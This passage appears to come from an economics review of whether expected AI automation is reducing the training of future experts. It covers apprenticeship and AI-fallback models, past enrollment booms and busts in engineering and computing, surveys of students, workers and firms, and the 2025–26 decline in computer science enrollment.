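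If AI could do the checking, the missing juniors would matter much less. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI checkers have the same blind spots as the AI they check, so using them creates false confidence. They assume this rather than estimate it, though a great deal depends on it. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10 percent of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of errors get past both, but if they always miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and 10 percent get through. The same is true of human checkers, who may share blind spots if they learned from the same textbooks or the same AI.

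The claim that practice will disappear also depends on routine work being hard to replace as a way to learn. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect practice in AI-run simulations to help people master skills faster. Such practice would add another source of expertise to the equation and, if large enough, would keep the stock from shrinking.

### Keeping workers in practice for when AI fails

An employer might keep people skilled just because it expects AI to fail sometimes. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI is better than its workers whenever it functions. In each of two periods, the firm decides how much work to give a worker instead of the AI. Using the worker lowers output now but builds skill that the firm will need if the AI fails later.

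Suppose AI gets 90 percent of tasks right when it is working, a worker gets 60 percent right, and AI is down 5 percent of the time. Giving the worker half the tasks for practice means about 14 fewer correct tasks per 100 now. If the practice raises the worker's success rate to 80 percent, the firm gains 20 correct tasks per 100 during later failures. Because AI is down only 5 percent of the time, the expected gain is 1 task per 100 overall. If that is the only benefit, the practice is worthwhile only if a task matters at least 14 times as much during a failure as at other times. If AI were down only 1 percent of the time, the task would have to matter about 74 times as much. A hospital might accept that emergency scans matter 14 times as much during a failure, but not 74 times.

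In the full model, workers learn best from AI that mostly works but sometimes fails. A firm with very unreliable AI may therefore give workers more practice as the AI becomes more reliable, but beyond some point, further gains in reliability reduce practice. Singh and colleagues treat reliability separately from capability (the quality of AI's output when it works) because the two can have opposite effects on a firm's decisions.

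When workers cannot change employers, the firm gives beginners the most practice. They have the most to learn, so each hour of practice adds the most to the firm's reserve of skill. When workers can leave, some will choose the employer that teaches them more. This gives firms a reason to offer practice to people who are already almost as good as AI. Added skill is worth the most to these workers in the job market, and the firm loses little output by using them instead of AI. Beginners can then end up with the least practice.

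Becker's prediction still holds if workers care little about what a job will teach them. In that case, their freedom to leave reduces practice, but it may not if they care a lot. Better AI can even increase practice, because workers in the model learn more when the gap between their work and AI's is wider. Of two identical firms, one may train people while the other hires from the pool of workers they share.

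These results about mobility depend on firms being unable to compete on pay, for example because salary bands fix what each job pays. A firm that can outbid its rivals may prefer to hire skilled workers instead of training them. Silicon Continent describes technology companies offering as much as $100 million to senior AI researchers while entry-level jobs disappear. The model also starts with workers the firm already employs, so it better explains who keeps practising their skills than who gets a first job.

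### What would have to be measured

In each of these models, employers could respond to AI by training more people or training them better. Whether they would depends on different facts in each model.

| Model | Training falls or gets worse if | Training rises or improves if | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garicano and Rayo | AI nearly matches trained graduates | AI makes graduates much more productive | Output of graduates and of novices who just beat AI, and the cost of taking on a beginner |
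| *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* | The best experts take fewer novices | Experts run many more projects, or AI creates new junior tasks | Whom novices work for and how skilled they become |
| Catalini and colleagues | AI takes the routine work that builds skill | Simulated practice replaces it | Skill gained per hour of work, study and simulation, and how often AI checkers miss the same errors |
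| Singh and colleagues | AI rarely fails and workers care little about learning | Workers choose jobs that build skill | How often AI fails, what failures cost, and how workers choose employers |

Some reduction in training could be an improvement, because apprenticeships in the original Garicano and Rayo model last longer than they should. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* that nobody outside the firm gains or loses from training in the version of the model with AI. That version therefore cannot show whether the public needs more experts than firms choose to train. In the model where novices copy their mentors, employers train too few novices under the best experts because novices cannot pay for places.

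Afrouzi and colleagues model an economy that can settle into either of two states. In one, managers use AI to create new tasks, which give juniors more to learn from. In the other, AI does most of the entry-level work and people learn little on the job. Cheaper AI increases learning in the first state and reduces it toward zero in the second. Firms' profits are about the same in both, so employers as a group would have little financial reason to prefer the state with more learning.

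Counts of junior jobs are the easiest to collect, but they could be misleading. Junior employment could hold steady while beginners move to weaker mentors. It could also recover without producing new seniors, as in Catrinescu's simulation. A better test would follow juniors whose employers have automated different amounts of their work and compare, after several years, how well they do the job without AI and how many AI errors they catch.

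## How students responded to earlier booms, busts and machines

Employers can only train people who apply, so the supply of experts also depends on how students react when a field's prospects change. Economists had several chances to study this before generative AI. Changes in research spending raised and lowered demand for American engineers, internet companies boomed and then crashed in 2000, and factories replaced workers with robots. In these cases students mostly reacted to jobs that had already appeared or disappeared, so the evidence on how people react to automation they only expect is indirect.

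### Engineers and the cobweb

Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, charted first-year enrollment in American engineering programs from 1948 to 1986. Enrollment fell to about 30,000, climbed to about 80,000 during the 1950s, dipped, and returned to about 80,000 in the mid-1960s. It slumped in the early 1970s, then rose from 1973 to a record in 1982. The number of 18-year-old men kept growing through the slump, so demography does not explain it. Enrollment rose and fell with research spending and with engineers' pay relative to that of other graduates.

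The economist Richard Freeman had explained such swings in *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976), which covers 1948 to 1972. The model has two main equations, in which a₁ to c₃ are positive numbers estimated from the data:

enrollment = a₁ × engineers' starting pay − a₂ × pay in other professions + a₃ × last year's enrollment

starting pay = −c₁ × number of recent graduates + c₂ × research spending + c₃ × output of durable goods

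Students respond to starting pay when they enroll, but they graduate four or five years later, together with everyone else who responded to the same pay. The US National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* uses the founding of NASA in 1958 as an example. Demand for engineers jumps, but training new ones takes at least four years, so pay rises sharply and employers complain of a shortage. The high pay attracts more students than the field needs in the long run. When they graduate, pay drops, people talk of a glut, and enrollment falls until engineers are scarce again.

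Suppose a field has 10 percent fewer engineers than it needs in the long run. Suppose also that each 1 percent of shortage raises pay by 1 percent, and each 1 percent of extra pay raises the number of engineers four years later to 0.8 percent above the long-run need. The shortage then becomes an 8 percent glut after four years, a 6.4 percent shortage after eight and a 5.1 percent glut after twelve. If students responded more strongly, so that the figure was 1.2 percent instead of 0.8, the swings would grow.

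### Telling extrapolation from foresight

Students in a cobweb model extrapolate by treating today's pay as a guide to pay at graduation. A student who forecasts also considers where demand is heading and how many others will graduate at the same time. If engineers earn a lot but engineering classes are already overflowing, a student who extrapolates will enroll, while one who forecasts may not. Researchers can look for this difference in how freshmen respond to the number of students already in school. Those students have not yet affected pay, so a freshman who extrapolates has no reason to consider them.

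Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, built a model in which freshmen take future pay into account. According to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, which discusses an earlier version, Ryoo and Rosen tried four assumptions about what students use to predict their pay: future wages, past wages, both, or current wages alone. They concluded that students look ahead, which makes enrollment less volatile than in a simple cobweb model.

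This is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds. Ryoo and Rosen say only that a model with "some forward-looking elements" fits the data reasonably well, and Freeman's model also fitted well. Syverson reports that the equations in the first version of Freeman's model explained about 90 percent of the variation from 1948 to 1967, and that an extended version tracked enrollment to 1986. Crowded engineering schools that turned applicants away could also produce the pattern that looks like foresight. More generally, Patnaik and colleagues point out that the same choices can result from many combinations of beliefs and tastes. For example, a student who avoids engineering may expect low pay or may just dislike the subject.

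Foresight is also least reliable when a trend reverses, because the reversal may not show up in statistics until years later. *Information Technology workers in the new economy* (Hilton, 2001), published in the US government's labor journal in June 2001, reported that demand for computing professionals was still growing although the dot-com bubble had burst. Employment in the computer industry fell by 15 percent in the crash. Few 18-year-olds would have seen the downturn if a writer for that journal could miss it.

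*Do completed college majors respond to changes in wages?* (Long, Goldhaber and Huntington-Klein, 2015) compared the majors that Americans completed between 1982 and 2012 with wages in related occupations. Majors most closely followed wages from three years earlier, when the graduates were freshmen. Students seem to have extrapolated from current pay, which may also have been the best forecast they could make. Women, Black and Hispanic students, and students with low test scores responded less, so a change in pay would also alter who enters a field.

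Estimates of how strongly students respond vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor and Elasticities of Supply* (Freeman) reviewed research on specific professions. *Skills, Majors, and Jobs* (Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues, 2023) used online job ads and alumni locations to estimate employer demand for each university's graduates in each major. *The Changing Importance of Earnings in College Major Choice* (Huntington-Klein and Ackert, 2018) sorted graduates from five national surveys into seven broad groups of majors.

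| Source | What rises by 1 percent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman | Pay in a specific profession | 2 to 3 percent more people entering it |
| Conzelmann and colleagues | Employers' demand for a university's graduates in a major | About 1.3 percent more degrees and course credits |
| Huntington-Klein and Ackert, people born 1950–1956 | Expected pay in a broad group of majors | 0.44 percent more students choosing it |
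| Huntington-Klein and Ackert, people born 1983–1987 | Expected pay in a broad group of majors | 0.26 percent more students choosing it |

Broad groups of fields probably respond less because students can swap computer science for electrical engineering more easily than for nursing. The apparent decline since the 1970s is uncertain because a separate survey of people born between 1981 and 1985 gave a response of only 0.03 percent, and students are unlikely to have changed so much in two or three years. Conzelmann and colleagues found that the response generally grew over longer periods, so the first few years after a shock may show only part of its effect.

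### The dot-com bust

The commercial internet gave students an unusually clear reason to study computing. Bound, Braga and colleagues (2015) report in *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists* that the number of computer scientists and software developers in the United States grew by 161 percent between 1990 and 2000, while the number of workers with at least a bachelor's degree grew by 27 percent. Computer science's share of bachelor's degrees rose from about 2 percent in 1995 to more than 4 percent in 2002.

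Internet stocks began to crash in March 2000, but the number of computer science degrees kept rising because many students had already chosen their major. By the US Department of Education's count, computer and information science degrees peaked at about 59,500 in 2004, when students who entered college in the year of the crash were graduating. The number fell by 36 percent to about 38,000 in 2009 and did not pass its old peak until 2015. Computer science had also slumped in the late 1980s, according to an article in Jewish World Review.

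During the bust, many Americans also feared that programming jobs would move to India and other countries with lower pay. A student who avoided programming for that reason was acting on a forecast, like a student who avoids it in 2026 because of AI. The fear of offshoring is therefore the closest precedent here for anticipatory skill disinvestment. But it coincided with heavy job losses, and degree counts cannot separate the effects of the two.

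Weinstein's *Local Labor Markets and Human Capital Investments* compares places the crash hit hard with places it hit much less. Computer science degrees fell by an estimated 8 percent at research universities in the areas with the highest share of computer jobs, but not at those in areas with the lowest share. The version published in 2022 reports that the shocks Weinstein studied also changed the mix of degrees nationally, so the local comparison captures only part of the response.

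Students probably respond most to jobs in places where they expect to live. Students far from Silicon Valley reacted less to the crash, but this does not seem to be because they heard less about it. Weinstein looked at students who had moved far from home for college and did not mind the distance. Those from the San Jose and Austin areas, the two biggest computer hubs, reacted about as much as similar classmates from elsewhere. Among less mobile students, those from San Jose reacted more.

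The same study found this local pattern in finance. After the 2008 crisis, business degrees fell 13 percent at private universities in the main finance centers, compared with 4 percent in areas with little finance. When Delaware changed its laws in 1981 to attract banks, the share of business degrees rose 15 percent at universities near Wilmington, and the effect was 90 percent smaller at those more than 50 miles away. If nearby jobs matter this much, layoffs at a local employer would probably deter more students than a national forecast about AI.

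Students who follow a boom can also end up worse off. *The Long-Term Consequences of the Tech Bubble on Skilled Workers’ Earnings* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) tracks skilled workers in France who entered the technology sector during the 1990s bubble. These workers started on 5 percent higher pay, but their pay then grew more slowly and they earned less in the long run.

### Robots and college enrollment

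In *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment*, Di Giacomo and Lerch (2023) compared American local labor markets that adopted industrial robots at different rates between 1993 and 2007, using differences in adoption that local conditions did not cause. Each additional robot led four more people to enroll in college, mostly in community colleges. Graduates also shifted toward applied fields such as computer science and engineering.

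Robots had made factory work harder to find, so people gave up less pay by studying. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Di Giacomo and Lerch add that college graduates often do work that requires cognitive and social skills, which is harder to automate. They show people moving away from automated work, but they do not test whether people moved before the robots came.

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* that young people entering the labor force bore most of the displacement from robots in Germany. Existing factory workers had more stable jobs, often because they took on new tasks in the same plant, and new service jobs fully offset the losses in manufacturing.

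### Whether the dips left a gap

None of these studies shows that a dip in enrollment caused a lasting shortage of senior people, but none was designed to count them. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Kuehn and Salzman, 2018) describes repeated alarms about a lack of engineers since the Second World War, especially after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Economists who checked pay, employment and graduation figures at the time found little sign of a classic shortage.

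One reason is that engineering employers have a large reserve of people to draw on. In 2013, only 38 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in engineering worked as engineers, so employers could try to recruit some of the rest. Between a fifth and a quarter of working engineers had a degree in another subject, and nearly 12 percent had no degree. Radiology has no such reserve, because hospitals cannot fill a gap with people who trained as something else.

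Employers also recruited abroad. Foreign workers made up 29.6 percent of the growth in computer science jobs during the internet boom, and Congress temporarily raised the yearly limit on skilled-worker visas from 65,000 to 195,000. *Pathways to Adjustment* (Bound, Braga and colleagues, 2013) found that pay rose more and employment less in the boom of the 1970s, when fewer skilled workers were available abroad, than in the internet boom. But recruiting abroad makes the field less attractive to local students. In a simulation by Bound and colleagues, computer science enrollment in 2004 would have been 20 to 25 percent higher if employers had been unable to hire more foreigners than in 1994, but the workforce would have been 4 to 9 percent smaller. These results depend on an assumption about how much employers cut hiring when pay rises.

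A training gap is also hard to see in a count of the whole profession. If careers last 40 years and a profession trains a fifth fewer people for ten years, it ends up with only 5 percent fewer members. But it will later have a fifth fewer people with, say, 15 to 25 years of experience.

Students returned to technical fields when demand recovered. Engineering enrollment began to rise again in 1973, and in the following years engineers' pay pulled ahead of other graduates' and research spending grew again, especially on defense. Computer science recovered during the technology boom of the 2010s. Johnson (2018), in *Computer Science Degrees and Technology’s Boom-and-Bust Cycle*, describes computer science degrees as growing in good times and plummeting when economies crash. Even when demand rises permanently, supply takes years to catch up. Shimotsu and Majumdar (2006), in *Enrollment Responses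 To Labour Market Conditions*, estimated that the Canadian market for scientists and engineers takes two to eight years to complete most of the adjustment, in addition to four years of training.

### What is different about AI

Employers recovering from the dot-com bust needed people to write their software. After an AI-driven slump, they might use machines to meet new demand. Hiring and pay might then never recover enough to bring students back, even if the public still needed people to check the machines' work. Ryoo and Rosen argue against subsidizing technical training ahead of demand unless governments know more about the future than students and employers do. Their argument does not cover the benefits of oversight that nobody pays for.

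People could also respond to earlier shocks by training for less affected work. A student who gave up on engineering in 1971 could choose another profession that was doing well, and a factory worker could train for office work that robots could not do. But generative AI can do parts of many kinds of office work. So far, students seem to be moving between exposed fields. Eckhardt and Goldschlag report that American computer science enrollment fell by 8 percent in 2025, while engineering and business, which are also highly exposed, grew.

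Foreign recruitment may also help less than it did in the 1990s, when American employers could hire from a growing number of Indian science and engineering graduates, whatever American students had chosen to study a few years earlier. Students in India now read the same forecasts about AI as students in the United States. If both groups avoid a field, employers in both countries will run short of new experts at about the same time.

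## What students, workers and employers say they will do

### American students and their majors

Surveys taken since the arrival of generative AI show what students believe when they choose a field, which degree counts from earlier booms and busts do not. In October 2025, the polling company Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes education after high school, asked 3,801 American college students whether AI's possible effect on jobs had made them think about changing their major. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 14 percent had thought about it a great deal and 33 percent a fair amount, for a total of 47 percent. Sixteen percent said they had already changed their major because of AI.

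Some reports give 42 percent instead of 47. According to Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* (2026), the lower figure covers only the 2,368 students working toward a bachelor's degree. The other 1,433 were studying for an associate degree, which usually takes two years, and a larger share of them had reconsidered.

| Group | Had considered changing major because of AI | Had changed major because of AI |
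|---|---|---|
| All students | 47 percent | 16 percent |
| Bachelor's students | 42 percent | 13 percent |
| Associate degree students | 56 percent | 19 percent |
| Men | 60 percent | 21 percent |
| Women | 38 percent | 12 percent |
| Technology students | 70 percent | 25 percent |
| Vocational students | 71 percent | 26 percent |

Fifty-four percent of business and humanities students had considered changing majors, as had 52 percent of engineering students. Students of health care and natural sciences were the least likely to have done so, at 34 percent each, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors*. Medical students thinking about radiology may be an exception.

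Gallup asked students whether AI had influenced their change of major, but not which fields they left or entered. The 16 percent would include a student who left programming for nursing as well as one who left history for machine learning. The figures by field are especially easy to misread because Gallup may have sorted students by their current major. If so, the 25 percent of technology students who had changed because of AI had moved into technology or between technology majors, and anyone who had left technology altogether would appear under their new field.

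Three students in an Associated Press report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *College students are changing course in search of ‘AI-proof’ majors* (2026), show how much students' plans can differ. Josephine Timperman switched from business analytics to marketing because AI can do the basic statistics and coding she was learning, but she kept analytics as a minor and plans to study it in more depth in a master's program. Ava Lawless, a data science student, was considering a move to studio art. Ben Aybar applied for about 50 jobs after a computer science degree, got no interviews, and enrolled in a master's program in the same subject. Aybar was reacting to the job market at the time, and Lawless partly to gloomy reports about it, so their accounts do not clearly separate forecasts from present conditions.

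Some people also enroll in college because of AI. Fourteen percent of bachelor's students told Gallup that preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling, and 12 percent cited concern about AI's effect on the job market. All these percentages come from an online panel that people volunteer to join, so they may not represent all students. Students also tend to change majors for several reasons at once, so some who cited AI might have switched anyway.

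### What Swiss teenagers would trade for a safer occupation

Asking people to weigh automation against something else they want gives a better idea of how much automation matters to them. Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026), in *Generative AI and Career Choices*, did this in early 2025 with 7,285 Swiss teenagers, most about 15 years old. At that age, about two thirds of Swiss students choose an apprenticeship in one of roughly 240 occupations, so the question resembled a decision they had just made or would soon make.

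Each teenager chose three times between two imaginary training programs. The programs differed in later pay, the share of tasks done with generative AI, and whether employers encouraged continuing education. They also differed in the risk, set at 10, 30 or 50 percent, that technology would completely replace the occupation within five years.

The prospect of replacement put the teenagers off much more than the technology did. They wanted 853 Swiss francs more a month, or 12.2 percent of a typical salary of 7,000 francs, to accept a risk 20 percentage points higher. For an equal increase in the share of tasks done with AI, they wanted only 113 francs more. When the two occupations carried the same risk and neither offered continuing education, they would have given up 101 francs to work more with AI.

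A teenager who cared only about average pay, and who expected to lose half their pay if their occupation disappeared, would ask for about 853 francs more in salary to accept a 30 percent risk of that happening instead of a 10 percent risk. Average pay is 6,650 francs with a salary of 7,000 francs and a 10 percent risk, and 6,675 francs with a salary of 7,853 francs and a 30 percent risk. Losing half one's pay is a plausible guess for someone who would have to start again in another occupation, so the teenagers do not seem to be overreacting to the risk.

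Girls wanted more compensation for the risk than boys did (920 francs versus 790), but in the Gallup survey, men were more likely than women to have reconsidered their major. These results are compatible if American men more often study fields that seem threatened, such as technology.

Higher pay might also bring many of these students back. In a pilot, larger pay differences dominated the teenagers' choices, so Gschwendt and colleagues kept salaries within 500 francs of 7,000. If a shortage of people who can check AI raised their pay by much more than 500 francs, the risk of automation might deter few applicants. But students choosing before the shortage would not yet see that higher pay.

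### Workers who learn about their own risk

Innocenti and Golin (2022), in *Human capital investment and perceived automation risks*, surveyed workers in 16 countries and found that those who feared automation were more likely to say they would train outside their workplace. The link was strongest among people who felt in control of their own lives. The sample was about 18,000 people, of whom 30 percent feared losing their job to technology, according to the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain* (2022). The study did not check who went on to train. It also did not experimentally change workers' beliefs about automation, so fearful workers may differ from others in ways that also make them want to retrain.

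As part of an experiment in the United States in March and April 2022, Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 workers and job seekers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years (*The Impact of Fear of Automation*, 2023). The average answer was about 35 percent. Among the best-paid tenth, people under 40 put it at nearly 50 percent and older people at less than 30 percent.

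Half the participants then saw the average answer that people in their occupation had given in a 2020 survey. Some read that it came from economists at Oxford, others that it came from people like themselves. Among participants who saw no average, fear of automation was associated with plans to retrain or change occupation. But learning that the risk was higher than they had thought did not make people more likely to plan either, though it did make them more likely to say they would join a union. They also favored higher income taxes and a larger universal basic income. These workers apparently wanted to be protected in their current jobs rather than to leave them.

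Information about automation did change training plans in a German experiment. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, surveyed 3,012 employed people in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They told a randomly chosen group what share of the core tasks in their occupation existing technology could fully automate, according to expert ratings from a government research institute. When first asked to guess this share, 67.5 percent of respondents guessed too low. The table shows how the information changed respondents' answers about the next two years, and has a separate column for occupations in which machines could do at least half the core tasks.

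| | Average without the information | Change among all workers | Change in highly automatable occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of further training | 40.7 percent | +2.3 points | +4.6 points |
| Stated chance of retraining | 27.1 percent | +3.4 points | +5.2 points |
| Share of pay they would give up while training | 9.6 percent | +1.3 points | +2.6 points |

Workers who learned how automatable their occupation was became more interested both in further training and in retraining for a different occupation. Further training meant a course of at least 120 hours that adds skills, usually for the current job. The occupations these workers said they would retrain for were no less automatable than the ones other workers named, perhaps because they had learned only about their own. The experiment did not establish whether they would use further training to maintain the skills needed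 to check a machine's work or to learn something else.

Two details limit what this implies for experts. Only workers without a university entrance qualification responded to the information, and most radiologists and engineers would have that qualification. Among workers who received no information, the stated chance of further training rose with the share of their tasks they thought machines could do, up to about half, and then fell, while interest in retraining kept rising. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if people invest in skills they will share with machines and abandon those they expect to lose.

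At the end of the survey by Lergetporer and colleagues, respondents could open a page about courses and funding, and 38.6 percent did. Those who had learned about their automation risk were no more likely to open it than the rest. The researchers did not observe whether anyone took a course.

It is unclear why the German workers changed their training plans and the Americans did not. The Germans learned what machines could already do, while the Americans saw other workers' guesses about the next ten years. Germany also subsidizes long training courses, especially for people in jobs that technology could replace, which may make retraining seem more realistic.

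### Employers

In the experiment with German tax advisers described earlier, the extra interest in training did not come with a pullback in hiring. *Beliefs about Bots* covers 1,736 firms, surveyed between November 2024 and April 2025. Firms in the treatment groups saw expert estimates of the share of their staff's work that technology could automate. The estimates were 62 percent for tax advisers and 100 percent for tax clerks, and almost every firm had guessed lower for clerks. Firms that saw estimates for all the occupations raised their own estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points on average.

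The firms did not change their plans to hire or dismiss people. Data from Germany's largest collection of job advertisements also showed no change in the vacancies they posted. The firms expected clerks to serve more clients and bring in more revenue, and they expected new work in compliance, legal technology and writing instructions for AI. Tax clerks had been scarce in Germany for years, so a firm that could automate part of their work may still have wanted all the clerks it could find.

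In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) presented recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms with scenarios about future automation in over 100 occupations. The recruiters planned to offer fewer training places, and to cut more when a larger share of tasks would be automated or automation would come sooner. If carried out, these plans would be anticipatory skill disinvestment by employers. The recruiters were told that automation was coming, whereas the tax advisers learned only what was technically possible, which may explain much of why the recruiters' response was less reassuring.

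The Swiss experiment also separates two reasons for the cuts. A firm may train fewer people because it will need fewer specialists, or it may still need the specialists but stop training them itself. The second reason accounted for less than a third of the average reduction, though its share was substantially larger when machines took over most of the tasks, and in routine or AI-exposed occupations. Even when a firm cuts training because it needs fewer specialists, it may train fewer than the public needs.

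Managers in Germany say they would be more likely to use AI instead of hiring a beginner for standardized tasks than for tasks that require judgment. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy in mid-2026. Half imagined a lasting need for more capacity in standardized entry-level tasks, such as maintaining data. The other half imagined entry-level tasks that require judgment, such as preparing individual recommendations. Managers rated their likelihood of using AI instead of hiring a beginner on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.2 for the standardized tasks and about half a point lower for the tasks that require judgment.

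The managers rated the importance of human review of AI's output at 4.3 out of 5 for standardized tasks and slightly higher for complex ones. A firm that acted on these answers would automate the standardized tasks first and still want someone to check the output, but its new junior staff would no longer learn by doing those tasks.

Rost and Stephany also asked firms how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. More than 60 percent expected no effect. For beginners, 31.3 percent expected AI to reduce their hiring and 5.5 percent expected it to increase it. For experienced staff, 24.9 percent expected a reduction and 10.1 percent an increase. These are shares of firms, not of jobs. Among firms whose revenue was falling and that expected it to keep falling, 41.9 percent expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners. Managers who have to cut costs anyway may attribute the cuts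 to AI.

The managers may also have answered without thinking about where their future experts would come from. The researchers had planned to ask early in the survey how important beginners were as a source of later talent, but moved the question to the end because they worried it would make managers think about the long term and change their other answers.

### From answers to actual choices

A randomized experiment can show that information changed what people said they would do, but not how many will do it. In the German worker survey, 45.4 percent cited money as an obstacle to training and 45.0 percent cited a lack of employer support, and news about automation removes neither obstacle. Workers' stated chances of training also look high. Most further training in Germany takes place inside companies and lasts 29 hours on average, yet the typical respondent saw a 41 percent chance of taking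 a course at least four times as long within two years. In the Gallup survey, three times as many students had considered changing their major as said they had changed it.

Hypothetical choices are probably more reliable when people face a similar decision in real life, as the Swiss teenagers did. But Gschwendt and colleagues say their study measures how much teenagers value features of an occupation and does not predict which careers they will choose. An experiment also gives every participant a clear risk figure, whereas in real life a 15-year-old would have to guess the risk and may never think about it.

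None of these studies recorded what individual students believed about AI and then followed them into a course or apprenticeship. The closest evidence on real behavior comes from *This time it's different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2025), which compared how young people in Switzerland searched for apprenticeship vacancies before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Searches moved away from occupations more exposed to generative AI. Few employers could have replaced anyone with ChatGPT so soon, so the shift is unlikely to be a response to jobs already lost. It looks more like anticipation than anything the surveys found.

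The searches do not show why young people looked elsewhere. Some may have expected those occupations to disappear, and others may have disliked the idea of working with AI all day. The searches also do not show where the young people ended up, or whether any apprenticeships went unfilled.

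## Enrollment records and the fall in computer science

Enrollment records show which fields students entered, which search data cannot, but they do not show why. In the United States, the fullest records come from the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects data from colleges accounting for 97 percent of the country's enrollment. Its count of students in computer and information science fell sharply in 2025, after the field had boomed for about fifteen years.

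### Two years of decline

The table shows the change in computer and information science enrollment from the same term a year earlier. The figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) and *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026), and from its research center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) and *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

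| | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 | Fall 2026 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates at four-year colleges | −8.1 percent | −8.4 percent | −12.4 percent |
| Undergraduates at two-year colleges | — | −11.2 percent | −12.3 percent |
| Undergraduates at colleges that grant mostly associate degrees and some bachelor's degrees | −3.6 percent | −9.3 percent | — |
| Graduate students | −14.0 percent | — | −10.4 percent |

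Most students enrolled in spring 2026 were already enrolled the previous fall, so the spring figures largely repeat the fall 2025 decline. Four-year colleges had about 659,000 computing students in fall 2024 and 606,000 in fall 2025. If the preliminary estimate for fall 2026 holds, enrollment fell further to about 531,000, about a fifth lower than two years earlier.

Press reports sometimes mix up the types of college. Fortune (2026) wrote that the latest decline followed a 3.6 percent drop in fall 2025, but that figure covers only the small group of colleges in the third row. The comparison makes it look as if the decline had more than doubled.

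Total undergraduate enrollment rose 0.6 percent in fall 2026, so students were not leaving college in general. Enrollment in health majors grew by 6.2 percent at four-year colleges, 4.3 percent at two-year colleges and 2.0 percent in graduate programs. Computer science students drop out more than others, but a change in dropout rates can explain little of the decline in computer science enrollment. Among bachelor's students who started in fall 2024, 85.0 percent of those in computer science were still in college a year later, compared with 93.1 percent in engineering. The computer science figure had fallen by only 1.3 percentage points in two years.

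Changes in what students choose to study appear sooner in counts of new majors than in total enrollment, which includes people who chose their major years ago. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers university computing departments in the United States and a few in Canada. In the 83 departments that reported every year from 2020, new computer science majors fell 12.9 percent in 2025. Total enrollment fell 4.1 percent, and the number of bachelor's degrees rose 12.8 percent to a record 32,266, because the large classes that entered a few years earlier were graduating.

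At some colleges the drop is much steeper. Princeton had 150 engineering students majoring in computer science in the class of 2026, 117 in the class of 2027 and 74 in the class of 2028, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends*. Carleton College in Minnesota had 73 seniors and 34 juniors in the major in fall 2026. Bensen (2026), in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*, reports that Stanford awarded almost 14 percent fewer computer science bachelor's degrees in 2026 than in 2025.

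All these figures are from North America, almost all from the United States. Comparable counts from other countries would help test whether forecasts about AI affect enrollment, since students there hear the same forecasts but face different visa rules, tuition and job markets.

### Three analyses that seem to disagree

If expected automation were driving students' choices, enrollment should be falling in other fields exposed to automation as well as in computer science. Three analyses published in 2026 tested this and appear to reach different answers.

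Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, measured fields' exposure to AI using course descriptions from 1,019 American colleges. Light extracted pairs of verbs and objects from the descriptions, such as "analyze data" or "write essays", and counted a field as exposed if language models can speed up many of these tasks. Light then compared enrollment in more and less exposed fields at the same college, before and after the release of ChatGPT. By 2025–26, a field's enrollment had fallen about 1.5 percent relative to that of a field one standard deviation less exposed. Enrollment in the two groups had not been diverging before ChatGPT, which makes it more likely that AI contributed to the change.

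Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs measured the risk that AI would displace workers in the jobs that recent graduates of more than 180 majors held between 2022 and 2024, and averaged it for each major. They found no significant link between this risk and enrollment before the 2024–25 academic year. In 2025–26, enrollment fell by more than 1 percent on average in majors with high risk and weak recent job growth, and rose by about 3 percent in majors with low risk and strong job growth. Durden (2026) quotes their method and results at length in *20 College Majors Most Exposed To AI Job Disruption*.

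Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, sorted 39 groups of degrees into fifths by how many tasks in graduates' usual jobs AI could do or speed up. They found that enrollment in the most exposed fifth was 8 percent higher in 2025 than in 2017.

| | Light | Goldman Sachs | Eckhardt and Goldschlag |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is counted | Seats in undergraduate courses | Students in each major at four-year colleges | Students in each group of degrees |
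| Measure of AI | Tasks taught in courses that AI could speed up | Risk that AI displaces graduates from their jobs | Tasks in graduates' jobs that AI could do or speed up |
| Years compared | 2025–26 with 2022–23 | 2025–26 with 2024–25 | 2025 with 2017 |
| Engineering | Less exposed | Lower risk | Highly exposed |
| Main result | 1.5 percent lower enrollment per standard deviation of exposure | Falls where risk is high and job growth weak | 8 percent growth in the most exposed degrees |

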